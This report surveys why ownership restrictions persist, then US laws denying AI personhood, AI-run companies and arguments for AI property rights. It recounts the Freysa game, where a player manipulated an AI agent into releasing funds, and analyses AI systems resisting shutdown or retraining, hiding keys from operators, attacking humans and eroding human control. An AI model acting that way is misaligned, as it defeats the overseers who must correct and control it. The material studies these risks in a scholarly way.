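The airline limit fits this theory poorly, because it has outlived two of its four original reasons. Medical practices fit it poorly for the opposite reason. Investors found a way around the ban even though the conflict between profit and patient care remains.

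The evidence on banks is harder to interpret. Baradaran's *Reconsidering the Separation of Banking and Commerce* (2012) argues for letting commercial companies own banks and cites a hearing held the year before the 1956 Act. A senator asked a member of the Federal Reserve Board whether banks in holding companies were lending to industrial firms under the same owner. The Board member couldn't "think of a single violation". But biased lending is hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it was rare.

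The response to the 2008 financial crisis suggests that public harm is not decisive. Public concern led Congress to adopt the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' conduct by limiting trading for their own profit. Baradaran treats the rule as a return to the restrictions that Congress had repealed in 1999, but Congress did not restore the ownership restriction, so banking groups could still own securities firms.

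### The difficulty of repeal

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that the procedures of most political institutions strongly favour existing law. A restriction could therefore survive because its opponents never get enough votes to repeal it, even if few people would vote for it today.

Congress's repeated failure to raise the limit on foreign ownership of airlines fits the explanation that restrictions last because laws are hard to change. But the same obstacles stopped Congress from closing the exemption for industrial loan companies (ILCs) in 2007. If loopholes are as hard to close as restrictions are to repeal, many old restrictions should end up bypassed. The separation of banks from securities firms fits this pattern quite well until 1999.

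The difficulty of legislating can't explain why the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act of 1999 ended that separation but tightened the bar on commercial owners.

### Arrangements that build up around a rule

Pierson mainly argues that rules can become harder to change as people adapt to them. Organisations pay set-up costs, learn to work within the rules, and coordinate with others who have done the same. They also make plans that assume the rules will continue. As these commitments accumulate, Pierson writes, the cost of leaving the existing arrangement "generally rises dramatically".

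The airline ownership limit is the best example of a restriction set by both national law and international agreements. According to the World Economic Forum's *A New Regulatory Model for Foreign Investment in Airlines* (2016), more than 4,000 agreements governed international flights, and about 90% of those negotiated since the Second World War contained some version of the nationality clause. The report describes national law and these agreements as separate barriers, which leaves airlines little reason to lobby for removing only one.

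Governments sometimes agree not to enforce the clause. The United States did so for Aerolíneas Argentinas when Spanish owners controlled it. But an airline relying on such a waiver could lose its routes if a later administration decided to enforce the clause, so investors still have a reason to avoid the risk.

Other restrictions didn't last, even though they were old and people had adapted to them. American banks had organised themselves around state borders for generations, and the rule against perpetuities was older still. The airline limit differs mainly in that more governments must act together to change it. Pierson's theory works best where changing a rule requires this kind of coordination.

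Commitments also build up around exceptions, as they did around Fox's ownership structure and the Citigroup merger, so a breach of a restriction can become entrenched in the same way as the restriction itself.

### Weak pressure

A restriction may also last because few people want to break it. The World Economic Forum report found no airline industry organisation campaigning to abolish the nationality rule in 2016, and a campaign by the International Air Transport Association appeared to have ended. Many large airlines had become more interested in keeping out foreign rivals, and they worried that demanding reform would antagonise their unions.

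Low commercial pressure helps explain why the airline limit has survived recently, but not why it survived the campaigns of 1991 to 2006. It also doesn't explain the restrictions on banks and law firms, since Wal-Mart, carmakers, accounting firms and investment funds all tried to enter those businesses. Low pressure can also result from a strong restriction, because companies have little reason to spend money on a campaign they expect to lose.

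### Comparisons that separate the explanations

The most useful comparison is between the two decisions Congress made about banks in 1999. Both restrictions were decades old and had large gaps, and the same lawmakers voted on them in the same bill. A general enthusiasm for deregulation would have threatened both. The clearest difference was that securities firms had changed sides while community bankers had not, which supports Stigler and Yandle. But the comparison can't rule out the public-purpose explanation, that research had weakened the case for separating banks from securities firms while the worry about insuring a carmaker's bank remained.

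The ownership restrictions on law firms and medical practices are also closely comparable. Both protect professional judgement, and investors use management companies to get around both. Lawyers have defended their restriction more consistently, and their rule against sharing fees limits what a management contract can pay investors. But investors started using these companies in medicine first, so the legal profession may be at an earlier stage of the same process.

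Airlines are much less helpful for choosing between explanations, because nearly every explanation fits. Organised unions, a military argument, a cautious Congress and thousands of international agreements have all favoured the limit, and investors have recently put little pressure on it. Trusts are uninformative for a similar reason, since the old limit had almost nothing in its favour except its age once the 1986 tax created a demand for perpetual trusts.

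The table best supports a combination of Stigler and Yandle. A restriction is more likely to last if an organised group keeps profiting from it and can give lawmakers a public reason to defend it. The other explanations mostly affect how hard it is for that group to keep the restriction in place. For example, foreign governments' agreements help unions defend the airline limit, whereas opponents of perpetual trusts would have to win in every state.

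### North Dakota's pharmacies and farms

Two restrictions in North Dakota provide a modest test of this conclusion. Voters have decided directly on both, according to the state Legislature's record of ballot measures.

| Vote | Question | For | Against | Share favouring restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1932 | Ban farming by corporations | 114,496 | 85,932 | 57% |
| November 2014 | Repeal the pharmacy ownership rule | 102,731 | 147,644 | 59% |
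| June 2016 | Let corporations own or lease up to 640 acres for a dairy or pig farm | 32,045 | 99,976 | 76% |

Since 1963 North Dakota has required pharmacists to own a majority of each pharmacy, which effectively keeps out chains such as Wal-Mart. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2010), supporters credited the law with saving small-town pharmacies, while critics thought it hurt consumers. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1973. The legislature refused several times to repeal it, most recently in 2011, when Wal-Mart and other retailers backed an intense lobbying campaign (Fox Business' *Voters next week to finally decide fate of unique 1963 North Dakota*).

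Pharmacists had an organised association and a public argument, so the combined theory correctly predicts that the law would survive. The 2014 result is harder to explain with Stigler's theory alone. He wrote that voters would reject the oil import quotas of his day in a direct and informed vote, and that if they didn't, the result would contradict his theory. North Dakotans voted directly on a rule that protects pharmacists from competition, and they kept it. They may have underestimated its cost, but many may reasonably have thought it was worth keeping. A local pharmacist told Governing that people had realised they still needed a local option, and the magazine reported that pharmacies were more available in North Dakota than in the country as a whole.

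Governing (2014) also reported that other states had similar laws and dropped them over the previous half-century. Pharmacists in those states presumably had associations and much the same arguments. If so, organised support from pharmacists can't be the whole explanation for why North Dakota's law lasted.

North Dakota's farm law began as a way to stop large out-of-state corporations from driving out family farmers, according to the law firm Fredrikson. In 2015 the legislature passed an exception for dairy and pig farms, but voters rejected it the next year by about three to one. The legislature tried again in 2023 with *Engrossed House Bill No. 1371*, which covered cattle feeding and poultry as well as dairy and pigs. The bill passed the House by 72 votes to 20, according to Prairie Public's *Legislature passes 'carve out' of the corporate farming bill for animal agiculture* (2023), and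 the governor signed it that April. The general restriction on corporate farming remained.

By then, some of the people the law was supposed to protect wanted to change it. The North Dakota Farm Bureau supported the bill and wanted to abolish the state's corporate farming laws, although it reported heavy opposition. AGDAILY, a farming news site, noted that livestock brought in 16% to 18% of the state's farm receipts, while the share in neighbouring states was double or nearly triple that. Farm groups hoped outside capital would help.

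A split among the beneficiaries fits the combined theory but may not explain the timing. The legislature had also favoured an exception in 2015, but voters blocked it. The farm law's survival therefore depended partly on who made the decision, which none of the seven features captures.

### Limits of the comparison

The eight restrictions in the table and the two from North Dakota are all American. Lawmakers elsewhere face different courts, parties and procedures, and Britain's quick repeal of its broadcasting restriction suggests that these differences can affect how long a restriction lasts.

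With so few cases, a feature can match the outcomes by luck. There are 56 ways to choose three restrictions out of eight, so a feature assigned to three at random would match the three survivors one time in 56. With seven unrelated features, there is about a 12% chance that at least one would match. Two matches would be much less likely if the features were unrelated, but the two that match here are related, because organised groups lobby the bodies that close gaps.

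Hindsight is probably a bigger problem. Securities firms score only "partly" as defenders because they changed sides in 1997. In the late 1980s they were suing to protect the restriction, so anyone scoring the restriction then would have written "yes" and might have predicted that it would last. A strong defender today is therefore weak evidence that a restriction will last another twenty years, unless there is reason to think the defender's interests won't change.

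The outcomes are also uncertain. If management companies have bypassed the law-firm restriction, having an organised defender would no longer distinguish the restrictions that lasted from those that failed. The outcome assigned to the restriction on medical practices is also a judgement.

A stronger test would follow one restriction across many jurisdictions, as Kroszner and Strahan did with bank branching in 39 states. State pharmacy laws would suit this method, since most failed and one survived. Researchers could score how strong the pharmacists and the chains were in each state before its legislature voted, without letting the result influence the scores.

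## What the law now says about AI systems owning or controlling assets

AI systems have never been able to own anything in the United States, because only a legal person can hold property and no American law has made an AI system a legal person. Four states have nevertheless passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. These laws do little to limit what an AI system may do with someone else's assets.

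### Title, authority and practical control

An AI system could have three kinds of power over an asset. Title is legal ownership, which a court will enforce. Authority is the owner's permission to use or sell the asset. Practical control is the ability to use or sell it, with or without permission, and often depends on having a password or cryptographic key.

Suppose a company keeps $1 million in an online account. It gives an AI agent the password and tells it to spend up to $50,000 on supplies. The company has title to the whole $1 million, while the agent has authority over $50,000 and practical control over all of it. If the agent sends $300,000 to a stranger, the company may have a good legal claim to the money, but it has to find the stranger to recover it.

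Companies can already give software a great deal of authority without letting it own anything. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed its terms. The contract binds the people or companies that used the programs. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can run. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that an AI agent called Luna decides the shop's stock and prices and hires its employees.

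### Why AI systems cannot hold title

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two theories of legal personhood. Under the dominant one, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties. Corporations, cities and ships already qualify. AI systems could too, but a legislature or court would first have to recognize them as legal persons. Until then, an AI system can't own a house even if a deed names it as the buyer, just as an animal can't inherit one through a will.

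The other theory treats personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties. On this view a state could, for example, let AI systems hold bank accounts without giving them any other rights. Whether an exclusion law would prevent that depends on its wording.

Alexander and Caviola (2026) consider the exclusion laws premature and write that these laws have little immediate impact because AI systems already lack rights. The laws mainly affect judges, who can develop the law through their decisions and might otherwise one day recognise an AI system as a person.

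### The four exclusion laws

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Idaho passed the first law denying AI legal personhood, though AI was not the main concern. The bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels staffed by robots. The resulting section, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2026), denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements".

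The Idaho law preserves the status of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022. This could mean individual companies or types of company. The second reading makes more sense, since the first would leave newer companies unprotected, but even the second might not protect a new type of company designed for AI systems. Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations that operate through AI.

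North Dakota followed in 2023. The original bill would have denied personhood to AI and corporations, but legislators replaced the ban with a definition. Under *House Bill No. 1361*, the word "person" in state law includes organisations and excludes AI. The definition does not apply if the context requires another meaning or another statute supplies one, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Liebman reads the law as a guide to interpreting statutes that does not forbid anyone to grant AI systems rights. For North Dakota, this is more accurate than Alexander and Caviola's description of all four state laws as bans on AI personhood.

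Utah's law, in force since May 2024, is stricter. It prohibits any governmental entity, including courts and the legislature itself, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI (Utah Legislature, 2024), although a later legislature could repeal the law. It defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person. A judge could take this to mean the full set of rights or any one of them, so it is uncertain whether a Utah court could let an AI system hold even a single account.

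The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*.

Tennessee enacted the fourth law in April 2026, after the House passed it 93 to 2, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Like North Dakota's, it excludes AI from the definition of a "person". The sponsors were partly responding to reports that companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But the law would bar AI systems from company office only where another rule requires the officer to be a "person".

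### Bills in other states

Alexander and Caviola count 12 states where legislators had introduced exclusion bills by September 2026. Many of the bills follow one of two models. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list of things that cannot be persons, which includes weather and astronomical objects as well as AI. Bills in Ohio and Wisconsin, and a second group in Missouri, deal mainly with AI and add specific prohibitions, such as bans on AI systems marrying, owning property or holding company office.

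| State | What the law or bill does | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Rules out personhood for AI | Enacted 2022 |
| North Dakota | Excludes AI from the definition of "person" | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the definition of "person" | Enacted April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; not law by September |
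| Missouri | Separate bills follow the Utah and Ohio models | Not law by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Would bar AI from marriage and from other rights and responsibilities | Not law by September 2026 |
| Ohio | Would bar AI from owning property and holding company office | Had committee hearings in 2025; not law by September 2026 |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Announced September 2026 |

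Many supporters of these bills worry more about liability than about AI systems becoming rich. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, wanted to make sure companies couldn't "shift off any accidents onto the AI" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, gave a similar reason for the Kentucky bill (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

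### What Ohio's House Bill 469 would change

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced *H. B. No. 469* in the Ohio General Assembly in September 2025. The bill goes well beyond the four enacted laws, with separate clauses on property, holding office in a company, and liability. It defines AI broadly enough to include software that solves problems by following fixed rules.

The clause on company office would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, or to a "similar role". A company could not name an AI system as its chief executive, but it could employ a human chief executive who approved whatever the system recommended, because the system would hold no appointment. The clause also leaves open what happens to contracts that an AI manager made before anyone challenged its appointment.

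The first part of the property clause would prevent the law from recognising AI systems as "legal entities capable of owning, controlling, or holding title" to property, including bank accounts and digital assets. On ownership, this would only confirm existing law. The word "controlling" seems to go further, but the clause restricts only what the law recognises. A company could probably still let an AI system trade from its account, and the law would treat the company as the one in control.

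The second part attributes all assets that an AI system generates or manages to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The developer, deployer and operator may be three different people. Suppose an AI system manages a $10 million account for a pension fund. One company developed the system, another offers it as an investment service, and the fund's staff operate it. Read literally, the clause could attribute the pension money to either company, though neither has any claim to it.

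A court would presumably avoid that result by leaving existing ownership unchanged. The clause would then matter mostly for assets with no clear owner, such as money that an AI system earned without instructions. But the developer, deployer and operator are most likely to disagree over those assets, and the bill doesn't rank their claims. It also doesn't define "attributed", which could mean ownership or only responsibility for taxes and debts. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* has a very similar clause.

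The Ohio bill is loosely drafted in other places too. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the legislature's research office, notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

Because an AI system could not be liable under the bill, its owner or user would generally be responsible for any harm it caused. The bill would not ensure that they could pay, since the owner can be a company with very little money. To recover from that company's parent, an injured person would also have to prove, for example, that the parent deliberately underfunded its subsidiary to avoid paying damages.

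The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, when the technology trade group TechNet testified against the bill. A year later, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that the state was unlikely to pass AI rules before legislators' December deadline. If the bill doesn't pass by the end of the two-year session, a legislator will have to reintroduce it.

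### Companies run by AI agents

A company is a legal person, so it can hold title to assets even if an AI system makes all the company's decisions. Alexander and Caviola point out that the exclusion laws don't address whether non-persons can run corporations.

Ordinary company law sets some limits by requiring human directors. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person (a human being). Britain requires each company to have at least one director who is a natural person, and Germany requires it of everyone on a public company's management board. These rules keep AI systems off boards but can't ensure that human directors think for themselves. British law also places some duties on a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors usually follow, but an AI system giving such instructions would not count because it is not a person.

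Limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible because their owners, called members, can largely design the management in a contract called an operating agreement. A proposal in Delaware would use this flexibility to create an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), with an AI agent running its daily affairs. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), the company could buy and sell property, take on obligations and go to court in its own name, at the agent's direction. Each AIC would have a single member, either a human or another company, and would operate under state supervision.

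Delaware's choice could matter nationally because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the official who would run the programme, and John Nay, chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, wrote the proposal. The draft would exempt many of the records that AICs submit from public disclosure, making it harder for outsiders to check who or what controlled an AIC. In October 2026 James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature.

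Existing exclusion laws might not stop an AIC from doing business in other states. American courts normally decide questions about a company's management under the law of the state where it was formed. A Tennessee court could treat the AIC as a person because it is a company, and still treat the AI agent as software. Ohio's bill would be harder to reconcile with Delaware's plan, because the bill would void an AI manager's appointment in "any" legal entity. Ohio and Delaware courts might then disagree about whether the same company had a manager.

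Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that such a company would in practice give its AI agent the rights of a corporation. They want the law to require that natural persons control AI systems, whether or not those systems have legal personhood.

### Companies with no members

Someone who wants to put an AI system in charge of a company may not need Delaware's plan. Stan reports that Nay co-wrote a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that the law in several states does not clearly prevent it. The law professor Shawn Bayern went further and had argued since 2014 that an LLC with no members could operate under a computer program's direction.

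In Bayern's method, a person forms an LLC, becomes its only member, and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act on a program's outputs. The founder transfers assets to the company and then withdraws. The company keeps title to the assets and remains bound by the agreement to follow the program. The program therefore directs a company that has legal rights, though the program itself has none.

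The main difficulty is that an LLC with no members normally has to close. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model that many states have followed, it must close after 90 days without members. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day limit is not among them, so Bayern argued that the agreement could remove it.

Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, replied that courts read statutes as a whole, and that legislators who wrote LLC laws assumed companies would have members. A judge could refuse to let a contract defeat that assumption. State laws also differ, and Delaware generally requires someone to become a member if the company is to continue. It is also unclear who would hire a lawyer to enforce the program's instructions if the company's bank ignored them. The argument appears to be untested in court, and the objections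 seem strong enough that a careful investor would not rely on it.

If a court accepted Bayern's argument, the exclusion laws would probably not change the result, because the legal person would be the company. Even Ohio's ban on AI managers might not apply, because the operating agreement could make the company's payments depend on a program's output without appointing the program to any role, much as a loan contract makes interest depend on a published rate. A judge could still decide that the program had a "similar role" to a manager's.

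A memberless company would be harder to supervise than a perpetual trust, because it might have no equivalent of a trustee for a court to summon.

### Assets controlled by key

An AI system can control cryptocurrency without using a company. A blockchain, the shared record on which people hold and transfer cryptocurrency, accepts a transfer signed with the correct private key, a long secret number. It does not check whether the signer owns the asset or is a legal person. An AI agent that has the only copy of a key is therefore the only one that can spend the cryptocurrency.

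An AI system can control assets without legally owning them. In a public game in November 2024, an AI agent called Freysa decided who received a pool of cryptocurrency, though no one had made it the legal owner. The game's developers told Freysa never to give the money away. Players paid to send messages trying to persuade it to release the money, and most of each fee went into the pool. After 481 failed attempts, a player convinced Freysa that its function for sending money out was meant for receiving money, and Freysa transferred the pool, worth about $47,000, to that player.

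Freysa's control was limited, since its developers had designed the game and could presumably have shut it down. An agent that created its own wallet and hid the key from its operator would pose a harder problem. Under ordinary law, a court would look for the person with the best claim to the assets, such as the operator whose money the agent had invested or a victim from whom it had stolen. That person could win the case and still not have the key. A judge can jail a person who refuses to hand over a key but has no similar power over software.

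Courts have more options if another company can block the transfer. They can order a cryptocurrency exchange to freeze an account, and the issuers of some stablecoins can freeze individual tokens. Bitcoin in a private wallet has no such intermediary. Ohio's attribution clause would identify somebody to sue in that situation, perhaps the agent's developer, but that person might be unable to recover the assets and might have to pay from other funds.

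### Federal and foreign law

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that opposed state-by-state regulation of AI and created a task force to challenge state laws in court. SAN reports that the order didn't address AI personhood. An executive order can't repeal a state law; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Congress had not overridden the exclusion laws as of early December 2026.

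The order has still affected the debate. At a March 2026 hearing on a Missouri Senate bill similar to Ohio's, the bill's sponsor, Mike Moon, said that it didn't conflict with the president's policy. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce feared that it did, and warned about expensive litigation and lost investment (Didonna 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). The risk of a federal challenge probably depends on the type of law. Tennessee's definition of "person" imposes no duties on AI companies, so the federal task force has little to challenge. Missouri's and Ohio's bills would also require companies to supervise their AI systems, which looks much more like the regulation that the order opposes.

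The same distinction would matter if Congress passed a broader law. A ban on state regulation of AI developers might leave state definitions of personhood in place, but a ban on any state law "relating to" AI could override them.

Europe has considered AI personhood and so far declined to create it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a future status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, so that they could pay for damage they caused. The Commission did not propose one. By 2020 the Parliament had changed its position and recommended that new liability rules begin by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

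In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled in a patent case that an inventor must be a natural person. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, had applied for patents on two inventions that he said an AI system called DABUS had made. The court also rejected his claim to the inventions as the owner of the machine. Ohio's attribution clause would instead assign whatever an AI system generates to a responsible person. But federal law governs US patents, and American courts also require a human inventor, so the clause could not give anyone a patent on an invention that an AI system had made alone.

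## The case for letting AI systems hold property and the case against

The exclusion laws aim to prevent AI systems from having legal rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that people would be safer if capable AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue. Their argument is based on what an AI system would lose by attacking people, and it applies whether or not AI systems are conscious.

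### A game between people and AI systems

The argument concerns AI systems that have somewhat different goals from their owners, can predict how people will react to them, and could either win or lose a fight against people. Salib and Goldstein set aside weaker systems, which people can switch off, and vastly stronger ones, which no law could restrain.

Under current law, an AI system is property, and its owner can switch it off or retrain it. The owner has a commercial reason to do so if a replacement would serve the owner's goals better. Being switched off or retrained would stop the system from achieving its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it did, police and governments would side with the owner.

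Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game with illustrative payoffs and two players, humans and AIs. Each player can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

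If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

The payoffs depend on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources that the loser would have used, fighting has downsides, including the risk of defeat, attacking is better than having to defend, and a fight in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that the conflict could have a different structure, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The game shows what would follow from these assumptions, but it isn't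 evidence that they are true.

Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't change the result, because a system that already expects its owner to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

### Why protection from shutdown is not enough

A legislature could instead forbid owners to delete AI systems, while still letting owners put them to work. This changes the model's payoffs when humans exploit the AIs and the AIs obey, giving the AIs 1,500 instead of nothing and humans 3,500 instead of 5,000. Neither side would gain by switching, because the AIs would get only 1,000 by fighting and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone.

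This peace is fragile. The AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so the total to divide must exceed 4,000. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both sides, although the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Humans would also gain by withdrawing the protection later, so the AIs would have little reason to trust it.

### How trade changes the game

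Contracts offer a better solution because both parties can gain from them. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with an ordinary sale. If both parties keep their word, each gets a payoff of 3. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, and so does a seller who takes the money and doesn't deliver. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade, and each gets 1. A court that makes cheats pay compensation cuts the payoff from cheating to 2, so both do better by keeping their word.

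A contract couldn't settle the larger conflict directly, because if AI systems broke a promise not to overthrow humanity, there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a series of smaller deals, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. An attack would end this trade permanently. If each round of trade is worth 3 to the AI systems, 1,667 rounds are worth 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 they would gain from a successful surprise attack.

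The AI system would also need property rights, since its owner could otherwise take whatever it earned. It would need the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it, too. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They fear these rights would let AI systems become much more powerful, perhaps without people noticing.

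### What the result depends on

The calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to the same gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more rounds were necessary. With their numbers, this is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per round. If each round is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and attacking is still better.

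A small chance in every round that trade will end has the same effect as discounting future gains. So an AI system that expected people to revoke its rights fairly soon might still do better by attacking. Larger gains from each round would make peace easier to sustain, but nobody knows how large they would be compared with what an attacker could seize.

Even when trade is the better option, each side will choose it only if it expects the other to do the same. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Property rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein favour granting these rights early, while AI systems are still weak, because giving up some of the profit from the systems' work would show that people intend to cooperate.

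People must also have something to sell, and they might even if AI systems could do every job better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare a tax return in half an hour but may still pay an accountant $300 to do it, because the lawyer could earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work. But if it was short of energy, it might not share any with people. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument would fail in that case.

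They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the idea that trade reduces violence, but none of these groups could copy itself or expected to outperform the other at every job.

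### Would AI systems protect human property?

In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems with property would have reason to protect everyone's property, even if human labour stopped being useful. If some of them seized human wealth, the others would have to worry that they might be next, and investment and trade would collapse.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth outside federal ownership. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they leave it alone mainly because nobody would trust American property rights if they took it.

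The argument fails if AI systems can seize human property without endangering their own. Assadi considers three ways this could happen. A single AI system might become so powerful that it doesn't need an economy. AI systems might coordinate well enough to keep the peace among themselves without property rights. Or they might agree that only AI systems can own property. Assadi thinks all three are less likely if many different AI systems join the economy gradually, and puts the chance of a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software at 5–10%.

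A serious objection to this argument is that the United States took the Cherokees' land in the 1830s despite having made treaties with them, and white Americans went on trusting their own property rights. Assadi replies that the removal hurt the United States, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars with them grew worse. But this harm didn't stop the removal. A line between AI systems and people could be as easy to draw as the line between settlers and Cherokees. Assadi thinks that denying AI systems rights would make the line sharper by giving all of them the same grievance.

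Assadi also expects property rights to improve AI systems. If a system could keep its wages, its developer would recover the cost of training only if the system chose to repay it, so developers would have a stronger commercial reason to build systems that shared their goals. However, that incentive would reward loyalty to the developer, which might not benefit anyone else.

### A company that people own and AI systems run

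The A-corp is a more cautious proposal, because people would keep legal ownership. *How to Count AIs*, by Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel, describes it as an AI-run company that can hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its human owners would have to disclose their identities.

The main purpose of an A-corp, a company with an AI manager, is to show who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. A single request to an agent can set dozens of copies and other agents to work, and many may disappear before anyone notices a problem. An A-corp would act through a secure digital key, and its AI manager could give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with a valid permission would legally count as the A-corp's own act, so the company couldn't escape liability by blaming the agent.

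The A-corp would use its own assets to pay for any harm. Its owners would have limited liability, so they could normally lose only what they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had given the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own, or ordered the wrongdoing. *How to Count AIs* favours limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but allows for unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it.

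Fines could also influence the AI manager, because it needs computing power to pursue any goal and a fine would leave the company less money to buy computing power. The manager would have a similar reason to give broad permissions only to agents that shared its goals, since others might waste the company's money.

Some businesses would choose to deal only with A-corps, because they would know whom to sue. But *How to Count AIs* gives four reasons why voluntary adoption would fall short:

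- Accident victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, don't choose whom they deal with.
- An AI agent could lie about belonging to an A-corp.
- Some customers, such as money launderers, want anonymity.
- Other businesses may avoid checking because it costs money and they would rather not know.

The law would eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant actions in public. Businesses would have to check their credentials, much as banks must identify their customers. A lighter version could cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

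An A-corp gives an AI system less than *AI Rights for Human Safety* recommends. If the owners can take the profits and dismiss the AI manager, as they could in an ordinary company, the manager has no secure property to protect. The arrangement might deter fraud or carelessness, but it gives an AI system less reason to keep the peace than secure property would.

### Losing control without a fight

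Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about a more gradual loss of human control. In their account, governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI systems take over more of the economy, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. This could happen without any AI system planning it.

Property could speed up the process by giving AI systems their own income to invest or spend on political influence. Suppose people own assets worth $900 billion and AI systems own $100 billion. People spend much of their income, so their assets grow by 5% a year, while AI systems reinvest almost everything and theirs grow by 10%. After 48 years, AI systems would own more than half of the total.

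Nobody in this example has stolen anything, and people's assets have grown about tenfold, to $9.4 trillion. Supporters of AI property could call that a success. But people might still be unable to outbid AI systems for land or energy, and secure property rights wouldn't do much for those who started with no assets, who would depend on wages or on help from others.

A peace agreement could also leave people with very little. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. The table extends the example to stronger AI systems.

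| AI systems' chance of winning | Human share that makes peace better for both sides |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 75% | 20% to 40% |
| 95% | 4% to 24% |

Peace is possible in every row of the table, but the human share shrinks as AI systems become more powerful. The argument that letting AI systems hold property would prevent war is therefore much stronger than the argument that it would preserve human influence.

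### Copies and responsibility

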